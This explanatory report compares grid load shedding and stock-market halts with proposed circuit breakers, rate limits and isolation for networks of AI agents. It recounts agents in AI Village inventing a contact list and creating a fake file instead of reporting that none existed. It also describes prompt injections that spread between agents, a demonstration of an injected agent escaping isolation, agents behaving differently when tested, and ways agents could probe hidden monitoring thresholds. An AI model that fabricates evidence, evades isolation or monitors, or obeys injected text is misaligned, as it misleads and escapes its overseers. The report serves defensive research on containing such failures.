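NERC issued an alert about these loads in May 2026. An alert can require utilities to report what they are doing about a risk, but the actions it recommends are not enforceable. On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards.

The first step is to decide who has to comply. NERC's standards apply only to companies on its registry, which has not had a category for data centers. NERC has proposed a registration threshold of 20 MW. Connection points in the 2024 event averaged 25 MW, which suggests that a good number were below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more of the load but require auditing many more companies. Small sites with identical equipment could still disconnect together, as rooftop solar did in Spain.

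NERC has until December 31, 2026 to submit the registration criteria and the first standards, according to Utility Dive. A plan for further standards is due by March 2027. The first standards will not include minimum requirements for riding through changes in voltage or frequency. PJM expects those requirements later in 2027. As of early December 2026, NERC's standards therefore do not require data centers to stay connected during an ordinary fault.

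Grid operators can act sooner by setting terms for connecting new customers. ERCOT has proposed ride-through requirements for large electronic loads, and PJM is considering its own. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, argued that such requirements need to be in place before the loads connect. Replacing an existing data center's backup system because it cannot meet the requirement is expensive, although changing a setting may be cheap.

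Inverters on wind and solar plants once tripped during minor disturbances for similar reasons. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, but binding national rules followed only in 2026. A useful rule for data centers would have to specify how deep and how long a voltage dip they must tolerate, how many dips in succession, and how quickly they must return from batteries to the grid. It would also need a limit for high voltage, which caused the second wave in July. An auditor could check the settings on paper, but as with PRC-029, only recordings of real faults would show whether the whole site complied.

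### Faster and more adaptive shedding

According to EPRI, some grids, especially on small islands, already trigger load shedding on the rate of change of frequency. In the South Australian case, a relay that detected the steep fall in 0.1 seconds and a breaker that opened 0.1 seconds later would have disconnected the first customers at 48.8 Hz instead of 47.8 Hz.

During the 2019 disturbance in Great Britain, some of the small generators that wrongly disconnected had relays that measured the rate of change of frequency. A load-shedding relay with the same sensitivity might black out customers unnecessarily.

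A relay that also uses the rate of change of frequency to decide how much load to shed needs an up-to-date value for inertia. If the shortage is 15 percent and H is 1 second, a relay that still assumes an H of 4 seconds would calculate a shortage of 60 percent. The fixed program in the earlier example would shed 28 percent, which is too much but much less dangerous. Adaptive shedding therefore needs a limit on how much load it can shed.

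Measuring feeders helps with the problem Britain had in 2019. EPRI finds that load shedding has tended to deliver less than expected in major events worldwide over the past five years. It lists local generation and changing patterns of demand among the reasons. Many operators used to check the available load only once a year or less, mostly for the hour of peak demand. Some now show in their control rooms how much load each stage would shed at that moment. NERC's working group has proposed a similar requirement for American utilities.

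The Iberian panel recommended a simpler measure, reverse-power blocking, which prevents a relay from opening a feeder that is supplying power to the grid.

| Feeder | Customers' use | Local solar output | Relief if opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | 5 MW | 25 MW |
| B | 25 MW | 10 MW | 15 MW |
| C | 20 MW | 22 MW | −2 MW |
| D | 25 MW | 33 MW | −8 MW |

Opening all four cuts off customers who use 100 MW and gives the grid 30 MW of relief. With reverse-power blocking, only A and B open, so the relief rises to 40 MW and the customers on C and D keep their power.

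The relay can measure the direction of power locally, so it still needs no messages from a control center. But blocking does not replace the feeders it leaves connected. If the stage was supposed to shed 70 MW, it is still 30 MW short, and a control center has to add other feeders to the stage before the disturbance to make up the difference. The control center could do this every few minutes and leave the relays to act on their own if communication failed.

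EPRI reports that several operators have already made their load shedding programs more adaptive and that many more are studying or designing such changes. None of these changes addresses high voltage, because a relay can measure a feeder's real power correctly and still raise the voltage by disconnecting the feeder. The panel therefore treated improving load shedding and protecting against fast voltage changes as separate tasks.

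## Circuit breakers, rate limits and isolation proposed for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025, researchers have proposed circuit breakers for AI agents, rate limits on their activity, and isolation that cuts the channels between them. Each control works only against some kinds of failure, just as load shedding could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. The tests so far have used small systems with a single owner.

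### How failures spread among agents

An agent usually treats another agent's output as valid, so a mistake can pass between them without triggering an error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and told another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a plausible name instead of reporting that there was no list, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, although people repeatedly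 told them there was nothing to find.

Malicious instructions can spread in a similar way. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text for an agent to read and obey as a command. If the text also tells the agent to repeat it to others, it can copy itself through a network like a computer worm. Lee and Tiwari described this mechanism in 2024 and called it prompt infection. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, investigators counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source that addressed AI agents directly. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the text or passed it on.

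Retries can turn a small fault into a large load. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analyzed 150 incidents in AI systems built from several interacting components. In one, a tool returned a malformed reply and the calling program kept retrying all weekend, which cost $2,400. The program had no rule for treating that error as permanent or for waiting longer after each attempt. Retries also multiply along a chain. If one agent delegates to a second, the second to a third, and the third calls a tool, and each makes up to three attempts, a single request can become 27 calls to the tool.

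Waiting for a slow tool can do as much damage as retrying. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy studied, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 percent within minutes, because stalled requests held memory and blocked others.

Many agents can also make the same choice at once, as the data centers in Virginia did. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which agents built on language models share a limited resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. In a hypothetical market, thousands of shopping agents might all switch to the same supplier, then all leave when it raised its price. The nearest real event is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms, which were not language models, helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion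 off American share prices.

Each of these failures needs a different control. Content checks can stop false statements and malicious instructions, which may not cause unusual traffic. A rate limit on each caller can stop a retry loop, but it does less when many agents make the same choice, because each may stay under its own limit. For example, 1,000 agents that are each allowed 10 requests a minute can overload a service that handles 5,000 a minute, so the service also needs a cap on total requests.

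### Breakers that act in stages

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of less capable agents that trade and delegate work. They argue that safety methods designed for a single powerful model would miss this, and therefore propose that agents operate in controlled markets with safeguards that include circuit breakers.

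The breakers would respond to signs of risk across the market, such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or one part of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

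Like these breakers, load shedding escalates in stages, but each relay measures frequency independently. The breakers need a monitor that can observe transactions across the whole market, and if it fails or falls behind, all the stages may fail together. Tomašev and colleagues intend the design for a future large network and do not test it or give threshold values.

One proposal would isolate a market of AI agents at two levels. The market would connect to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways, and people would check outputs before they affected the real world. Firewalls would also divide the market into sub-markets, so an agent that runs code could call one that reads data only through a deliberately slow gateway. If an agent created new agents too fast, the system could quarantine it and restrict its resources.

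Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety conflicts with usefulness, because the market is only worth running if it affects the outside world, and each channel that allows this is also a possible escape route. They also doubt that human checkers could keep up with very large volumes of activity.

### Who can act

A circuit breaker works only if someone owns it. Reid and colleagues sort networks of agents into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

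| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can limit or stop agents | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization that deploys every agent | That organization, across the whole system | Caps on sub-agents and requests; shutdown that reaches every sub-agent |
| Federated governance | Several organizations under a shared agreement | Each organization for its own agents; the shared platform for what passes between them | Throttling or a pause when total use crosses a threshold; delays before transactions take effect |
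| Open environments | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Each organization, for its own agents only | Hard limits on its own agents' actions; treating all other agents as untrusted |

Even a sole owner can fail to stop its agents. If an agent has launched sub-agents to do part of its work, shutting it down may leave them running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, and an expiry time for each agent in case the signal fails.

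A shared platform can monitor things that no single participant can, such as the combined demand of all participants' agents. It can also enforce limits on all of those agents, whereas a company that limits only its own may lose out to competitors.

In open environments, nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Operators of marketplaces, tool registries and identity services would have to act together, and Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has convened them to plan this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other companies' business.

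An organization can enter the open tier without noticing. For example, a company might build a help desk for human customers and control every agent in it. If a customer then sends their own agent, the system includes an agent the company cannot inspect or stop.

Open networks also weaken rate limits, because one person can run many agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 90 agents per person. A limit of 10 requests a minute per agent would allow the average owner about 900 requests a minute. A limit per owner would prevent this, but it requires a reliable way to link agents to their owners, which open networks lack.

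When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that many used several agents but few had deliberately connected them yet. This leaves time to design controls, but it also means there is little experience so far of how large networks of agents fail.

### Breakers that disconnect when they fail

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies circuit breakers to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. It distinguishes accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system actively resists control. Breakers suit accidents because cutting the links between systems should stop the process, so operators can investigate and reset the breakers. Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation against an adversarial system, which might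 otherwise wait for the reset. Officials authorize each step of the escalation and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is contained.

The breakers would exist at three levels:

- A single facility or organization would have automatic kill switches, rate limits and points at which a person must approve further action.
- National authorities would be able to order shutdowns across whole sectors and to split networks along boundaries prepared in advance.
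- Governments would agree on procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries.

A false trip does more harm at each higher level. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most extreme measures, such as a widespread shutdown of power supplies.

Gruetzemacher also requires breakers to fail safe, meaning that a compromised breaker disconnects the system by default. Transmission grids usually do the opposite. A typical breaker on a high-voltage line needs battery power to trip, so if the battery is dead, the line stays connected and engineers rely on backup protection to clear a fault. Engineers accept this partly because losing many healthy lines at once could black out a region.

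Failing safe makes sense for agents if an hour of unsupervised activity could do more harm than an hour's outage, but it makes outages more common. Suppose a task passes through ten agents in sequence, and each one's breaker is out of order 0.1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the task is unavailable about 1 percent of the time, or 87 hours a year. If all the breakers depend on one monitoring service, a fault in that service, or an attack that disables it, would disconnect every agent at once.

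Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" that runs diagnostics until operators have confirmed that the cause is gone. Gruetzemacher's paper doesn't cover detection, so it describes what to disconnect but not how an automatic breaker would be triggered.

### Tests on small systems

Paul and Nandy ran the most informative experiment, using a question-answering system they built with six components: a router for questions, a document search, a program that reorders the results, a language model that writes the answer, a component that runs four tools, and an orchestrator that coordinates the rest. The language models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. Paul and Nandy introduced 23 kinds of fault, such as a slow tool or a corrupted number, and ran each 100 times with and without each control.

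| Control | What it does | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and returns a fallback answer | A failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds per request, and 30 seconds of fallback answers after each trip |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request budget | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
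| Quality gate | Checks the quality of what one component passes to the next | Caught 73% of faults that caused no visible error | A median of 120 milliseconds per request |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense, for example whether a value is within a plausible range | Caught 81% of errors in meaning that passed format checks | 80 to 150 milliseconds |

Systems with at least three of the controls recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that this is a weak baseline, because many companies already use retries with increasing delays. The gain over systems with such retries is probably smaller.

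The second test involved more agents but is weaker evidence. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution, linked by 15 dependencies. They forced the agent that coordinates trades to fail its safety check. Their system then blocked the two agents that directly used the failed agent's output and four more that depended on those two. The other ten kept working.

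This result was guaranteed, because Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the rule blocks exactly those agents that depend on a failed one, directly or through others. The simulation ran no language model, so it shows that the program follows the rule but not that the rule would contain a real failure.

The rule also has a problem similar to over-shedding, because it blocked one agent that had a second, healthy source of information. This does little harm in a network with 15 dependencies, but in a denser one where each agent supplied three others, one failure could block 39 agents within three steps. Feedback loops make this worse, because every agent in a loop depends on all the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this by treating each pass through a loop as a separate copy of the agents and capping the number of passes.

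Both tests assume an owner who knows how the parts connect and can install controls on all of them. In an open network, a company's breaker can protect its own agents from a failing partner, but the company cannot make the partner install one. Owners may also overlook connections. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system relies on owners to declare dependencies, and they might well leave out something like the shared file through which the false contact list spread in AI Village.

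A circuit breaker in an open network could also overload another provider. In Paul and Nandy's system, a tripped breaker returned a fallback answer, but many companies would prefer to send the request to another provider. If thousands of them did this at once, the second provider would have to carry the first one's load, as the remaining power lines into a city do when one trips.

For systems like those tested, the kind most companies now run, the experiments still support putting a circuit breaker around each component and giving each component its own resources. Paul and Nandy caution that their percentages come from one design under controlled conditions, and that systems with 20 or more components can fail in ways they did not test.

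### Wrong answers that look normal

Ordinary software breakers count errors. When one program calls another over the web, the reply includes a status code, and code 200 means that the request succeeded. A breaker that monitors these codes will trip if a service crashes or stops responding, but not if a language model returns a fluent, wrong answer, because the code is still 200.

In one company's system, a scheduled job changed the method for indexing documents but not the matching method for reading questions. The search kept returning the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote confident answers from them. Every component passed its health check, and nobody noticed the problem until a user complained nine days later. Paul and Nandy found silent failures of this kind in 51 percent of their incidents. These failures took an average of 4.2 days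 to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

Paul and Nandy therefore argue that a breaker should also respond to measures of quality, such as the relevance of retrieved documents. This adds the risk that a quality check could reject good answers. They report the delay their checks add but not how often the checks were wrong.

Even a low false-rejection rate can cause many false trips. Suppose 1 percent of answers are bad, and a check catches 73 percent of them but also rejects 2 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it correctly rejects 73 and wrongly rejects 198, so almost three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. If five rejections in 30 seconds trip a breaker, then at one request per second the breaker rarely trips by mistake, because the check wrongly rejects only about 0.6 answers in each 30-second period. At ten requests per second, the check wrongly rejects about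 six, so the breaker would trip repeatedly with nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Nagaraj show that a common way of setting a monitor's threshold can cause false alarms. Their monitor converts the text of an agent's reasoning into a list of numbers and flags the agent if the average of its latest 100 runs is too far from the average of up to 500 approved runs. The common method sets the threshold by splitting the approved runs in half and measuring how much the averages of the two halves differ by chance. For the highest-risk agents, each half has 250 runs. An average of 100 runs varies more, so the live comparison has about 50 percent more random variance than the threshold allows for. With the threshold set this way, the monitor flagged roughly 90 percent of healthy high-risk agents instead of the intended 5 percent.

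They corrected this by calibrating with samples of the same sizes as those used in live monitoring. In one simulated run, the monitor then flagged all seven agents whose data they had altered and none of the ten healthy ones. The alterations were large and the data artificial, so the test gives little evidence of how well the monitor would detect subtle changes in a real agent.

A well-calibrated monitor still gives false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept a false alarm rate of 5 percent for each of the four highest-risk agents, 1 percent for each of the next six and 10 percent for each of the remaining seven. That adds up to about one false alarm per round of checks, even if all 17 agents are healthy.

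A small deviation only sends the agent to a human reviewer. A deviation of more than 1.5 times the threshold puts the agent in quarantine and blocks whatever depends on that agent. A smaller deviation has the same effect if it stays unresolved for too long, which is two days for a high-risk agent. If reviewers fall behind, false alarms they haven't cleared in time will also put agents in quarantine.

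### When isolation fails

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents had communicated with one another even though their operators had meant to isolate them. Operators therefore have to test isolation rather than rely on the design alone.

According to Reid and colleagues, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated one way for an agent to escape isolation. They used a prompt injection to make the agent set up a new chat connection, through which it then accepted messages from a bot the attacker controlled. A list of approved channels would not have included this connection, which did not exist when the designers wrote the list. Preventing this requires blocking the agent from opening connections that its owner has not approved.

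Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, because a shared file, database or public collection of tools can carry an error or a malicious instruction between them. If an attacker alters a popular tool, it can return the usual data with hidden commands added, and these reach every agent that uses the tool. Cutting the message channels between two agents does not stop this if both still call that tool.

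Reid and colleagues recommend tests in which people act as the agent and try to get past its restrictions. They also suggest testing the whole system with one deliberately compromised agent, because testing each agent alone cannot show whether an attack spreads. Such tests can find leaks but cannot rule them out, and a tool or connection added later can create new ones.

### Whether any of this is ready to use

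In March 2026, 30 experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia, Spain, to identify security and privacy problems with AI agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. They consider several ways to contain cascades, including agents that supervise other agents, monitoring tools similar to antivirus software, firewalls that filter what agents send and receive, and oversight shared among several organizations. They conclude that none is mature enough for confident use in the real world.

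An agent may act differently when connected to others than when tested alone, and may change its behavior if it detects a test. Developers also update models and tools after approval. Jenkins and colleagues therefore argue for continuous auditing, but say that the methods for doing this at scale are at an early stage. Supervising agents with other agents adds computing costs and raises the question of who checks the supervisors.

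The workshop collected expert judgment and did not test any mechanism. It took place before Paul and Nandy, Narayanan and Nagaraj, and Reid and colleagues published their work. But the later experiments do not resolve its main objection, that containment must account for the whole network around an agent, because each covered a small system whose connections the researchers already knew.

Gruetzemacher is more optimistic and argues that developers can design and deploy circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, since markets, reactors and power grids already use them. The argument is convincing for a single company, which can cap requests and install error-counting breakers with well-established software methods. Breakers that judge the quality of answers are less proven, because nobody has shown how often they would trip by mistake in normal use. It is also doubtful that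 breakers spanning several companies would face so little political difficulty, since the companies would first have to agree on who may stop whose agents.

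## What could trip a circuit breaker for AI agents

A circuit breaker needs something to measure. Load-shedding relays measure frequency. It suits the task because every relay can read it locally, it reflects the balance between generation and load across the whole island, and it is hard to fake, since changing it takes a huge amount of real power.

Networks of AI agents have no equivalent of grid frequency, because nothing physically couples the agents as a grid couples its generators. When one agent passes a false statement to another, no measurement changes elsewhere in the network. Circuit breakers for agents therefore have to use signals that cover only part of the network, that someone must collect centrally, or that agents can manipulate.

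### The candidates

| Trigger | Who can read it directly | What it reflects | How hard it is to fake | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at a shared service | The service and, roughly, its callers | Demand against capacity at that service | Fairly hard, since raising it takes real requests | Quick wrong answers, malicious instructions |
| Error rate | Each caller | Health of the services it calls | Easy, since a faulty service can report success | False content in a valid format |
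| Transaction rate | Each party for its own activity, the platform for everyone's | How busy the network is | Easy to inflate, or to hide across many accounts | False information that spreads slowly, a few very harmful actions |
| Price movement | Everyone in a market with public prices | Supply and demand in that market | Costly in a busy market, cheap in a small one | Collusion at a steady price, harm to outsiders |
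| Correlation between agents' actions | Only someone with data on many agents | Whether agents are moving together | Moderately hard, since agents can vary their timing | One agent's failure, a chain of dissimilar actions |
| Quality score | Whoever runs the check | One output at a time | Depends on how well agents learn to satisfy the checker | Overload, errors the checker also makes |

None of these matches frequency on all three counts. Waiting time comes closest for overload, but it covers only one service.

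A quality score could have caught the failure at the company whose search system returned irrelevant documents for nine days. The average similarity between questions and documents had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, well below the cutoff of 0.62 that Paul and Nandy used in their test system. Another system would need its own cutoff. Paul and Nandy also found that no single control addressed more than 40 percent of the kinds of failure they studied, which is a reason to combine several triggers.

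Correlation is the only candidate that measures the behavior of the whole group. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shared platform look for synchronized price changes, bids that reinforce one another and sudden switching between sellers. They cite evidence from German gas stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms could not communicate directly. But competitors also raise prices together when their costs rise, so the platform has to distinguish collusion from a common reaction to the same news. Correlation can also appear too late to be useful, as it did with the data centers in Virginia, which gave no sign of moving together until the same voltage dip reached them all.

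A shared budget may be the nearest equivalent to grid frequency. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a pool of credits, refilled daily, for an outside service. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and all their work stops. If the platform displayed the remaining balance, every agent could see the effect of the team's combined use, and no agent could change the balance without spending credits.

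Suppose the pool's 24,000 credits have to last a day and the agents use 12,000 in the first six hours. They then have to cut their use from 2,000 credits an hour to about 670. Each agent could cut its own use by two thirds without messaging the others. But the balance measures only one resource, and an agent can pass on a malicious instruction using almost no credits.

### How online services shed load

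In software, load means incoming requests. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 120. Its queue grows by 20 every second, so after five seconds a new request has to wait a full second. If callers give up after one second and try again, the retries add to the queue, and soon the service works only on requests that nobody is waiting for.

The service can prevent this by immediately refusing 20 of every 120 requests and answering the rest promptly. The simplest trigger is the length of the queue, but a queue of 100 means a one-second wait at a service that answers 100 requests a second and a ten-second wait at one that answers 10. Many systems therefore measure waiting time directly by recording when each request enters and leaves the queue.

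A short burst of requests does not call for shedding. CoDel, a method for network equipment that Kathleen Nichols and Van Jacobson published in 2012, starts discarding data packets only when the delay has stayed above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds. It then discards them increasingly often until the delay falls. Load-shedding relays pause before tripping for a similar reason.

Engineers at the Chinese messaging service WeChat described a larger scheme in 2018. Each server starts rejecting requests when their average wait exceeds 20 milliseconds, well before the 500 milliseconds at which callers would give up. It rejects the least important kinds of request first, and within each kind it ranks users in an order that changes every hour, so the same people do not always lose service. The server also sends its current cutoff to its callers, which then stop sending requests that it would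 reject.

When a task needs several calls, ranking users works better than refusing requests at random. If an overloaded server refuses half of all requests at random, a task that needs four successful calls has only a 1 in 16 chance of finishing. If it refuses every request from half the users, the other half can finish their tasks. This matters for AI agents because they often make many calls for one task, and a task abandoned halfway may have to start again.

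### How senders slow down on the internet

Internet congestion control relies on senders to reduce their own load. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 to 40 bits per second. Computers were resending lost packets into a network that was already full, much as agents can overload a failing tool with retries.

Jacobson published a remedy in 1988. Each sender treats a lost packet as a sign that a queue on its path is full, and sharply reduces its rate. While packets arrive safely, it slowly raises the rate again. In a common version, the sender halves its rate after a loss and otherwise adds a small fixed amount per round trip.

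This rule also tends to divide capacity fairly. Suppose two senders share a 100-unit link and fill it by sending 80 and 20. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, and then each adds 25 until the link is full again at 65 and 35. The next cycle ends at 57.5 and 42.5. The gap shrinks from 60 to 30 to 15, although the senders exchange no messages and no central controller assigns their shares.

In congestion control, as in under-frequency load shedding, every participant follows a fixed rule based on a local signal. But a congestion signal covers only one path, and it can be wrong. A sender on a poor wireless connection may lose packets to interference and slow down even though the network has spare capacity.

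The rule also depends on cooperation. A sender that refuses to slow down takes the capacity that others give up, and a program that opens ten connections can get ten shares. The internet still works because most computers run standard software with congestion control built in. Companies that build agents can change the rule more easily and gain more by doing so, so Reid and colleagues want the shared platform to enforce limits through quotas, rationing or prices.

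### Stock-market halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with public thresholds and participants who can plan around them. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, pause it for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and halt it for the rest of the day at 20 percent. Each 15-minute pause can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges arrived at these levels by trial and error, according to their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced the first halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day.

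| Date | Thresholds in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 1997, United States | 350 and 550 points on the Dow, about 4.5% and 7% that day | Trading reopened after the first halt and reached the second threshold 24 minutes later |
| May 6, 2010, United States | 10%, 20% and 30% | The Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, with no market-wide halt |
| January 4 and 7, 2016, China | 5% and 7% | Trading reached both thresholds on both days and closed early |
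| March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, United States | 7%, 13% and 20% | Each day had one 15-minute halt |

In 1997 the stock market's circuit-breaker thresholds were too low and too close together. The market had fallen 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, so a fall of that size hardly justified an emergency stop. The exchanges then raised the thresholds so far that the flash crash of 2010 did not reach them.

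According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the crash began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms then passed contracts rapidly back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the selling program's formula, that volume alone called for selling another 2,400 contracts. A breaker or an agent that treats a high transaction rate as a sign of healthy demand could make the same mistake.

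The futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the contract reached its low for the day (IFM, 2011). The timing suggests that even a very short halt can help, though it does not prove that the halt caused the recovery. Some shares fell as low as one cent that afternoon, but the market-wide breaker did not trip. Regulators later added limits for individual stocks and lowered the market-wide thresholds.

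The exchanges also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group considered using the price of a single traded product, but a temporary imbalance of orders can distort that price more easily than it can distort an index of 500 stocks. The index is therefore fairly hard to fake, but exchanges cannot measure it locally the way relays measure frequency. One company calculates it every second and distributes the result, and the group wanted an independent calculation as a backup.

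The March 2020 halts showed another problem with relying on a distributed signal. The stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, but the Chicago futures exchange did not receive the same data feed. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

### Do traders rush toward a threshold?

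China's stock market breaker took effect at the start of 2016 and lasted four trading days. A 5 percent move in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that when trading resumed after the first pause on January 4, investors hurried to sell before the full-day halt locked them in. The index's loss reached 7 percent in seven minutes, on the highest volumes of the day. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016) reports that on January 7 the first pause came at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed for the day around 10:00.

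The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

Economists call this kind of rush the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market with a breaker and found that prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their data supported the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese stocks that also had individual price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. Some research on the Chinese halts does not find such an effect.

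In the United States, by contrast, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds. On all four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the index fell further after the halt but began to recover before its loss reached 13 percent, although on March 16 it came within a percentage point. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

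Both groups represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own breakers. The four halts also gave little opportunity to observe a rush toward the 7 percent threshold, because three of them came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second. In the fourth, on March 18, the index drifted down to the threshold over a couple of hours.

The spacing of the thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. In China, only two percentage points separated a short pause from a full-day halt, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. In the United States, six points separate two short pauses. AI agents could react faster than human investors, so a breaker for them would need wide gaps between its stages, especially before a stage that locks everyone out. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by volatility rather than at a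 set price level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

### Published or hidden thresholds

Grid operators can publish load-shedding thresholds because a relay set at 59.3 Hz acts the same way whether or not anyone knows its setting. Neighboring utilities also need to know each other's settings to coordinate. But AI agents might change their behavior if they knew a threshold, so Reid and colleagues say that breakers on shared resources must keep their trigger conditions hidden from participants. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise withhold details of a market's monitoring and oversight from all the agents in it.

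Whether a threshold should be secret depends on whether an agent that stays just below it still does harm. When a service publishes a limit on waiting time, agents that slow down to avoid reaching it reduce the load, as intended. But if a platform publishes the degree of price correlation it treats as collusion, agents can vary their prices just enough to stay below it and keep overcharging customers. Secrecy is more useful for detecting collusion or attacks than for preventing overload.

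Shared resources, the case Reid and colleagues have in mind, are harder to classify. An agent that knows a shared pool is about to close may rush to take what it can, as investors did in China. The platform could remove much of this incentive without secrecy by throttling the heaviest users first, so that an agent that rushed would lose access sooner.

In a 2016 survey of trading venues, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues (*Circuit Breakers*) found that 92 percent of those with circuit breakers published the thresholds and how they set them. A few withheld some of this information, partly for fear that traders would trigger a halt on purpose. AI agents might also trip a breaker on purpose, for example to interrupt a competitor's business.

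A separate study by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, *Managing Excess Volatility*, compared 3,271 single-stock trading interruptions in Frankfurt, which hides its thresholds, and Madrid, which publishes them. It found that disclosure made no difference to how well the interruptions worked. This is weak evidence because the study covered only two exchanges, and Madrid also had longer interruptions and wider thresholds.

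The study's clearer lesson is that outsiders can estimate hidden thresholds. The study estimated Frankfurt's thresholds from the largest price movement before each interruption. In Madrid, where the estimates could be checked against the actual thresholds, more than 81 percent were accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

Agents could also probe for a hidden limit. Suppose a platform throttles any agent that exceeds a limit somewhere below 1,000 requests a minute. An agent can try 500, then 250 or 750, and find the exact limit in about ten attempts. A thousand agents could find it in one round if each tried a different rate and they shared their results.

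Secret limits also create problems for honest participants. Companies can't design their agents to respect a limit they don't know, and they can't easily contest a halt they consider mistaken. An operator could also quietly apply a looser limit to its own agents.

### Middle ways

Some of these problems have partial solutions that keep the exact setting from agents but still give an auditor something to check.

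| Arrangement | What agents know | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public setting | The exact threshold | The setting and the logs, which outsiders can partly check too |
| Public performance target, secret settings | The result the breaker must achieve | Whether the breaker achieves it in a test |
| Random setting within a public range | The range | The method and the record of settings |
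| Secret setting with a public fingerprint | Nothing until the operator reveals it | Whether the operator changed the setting afterward |

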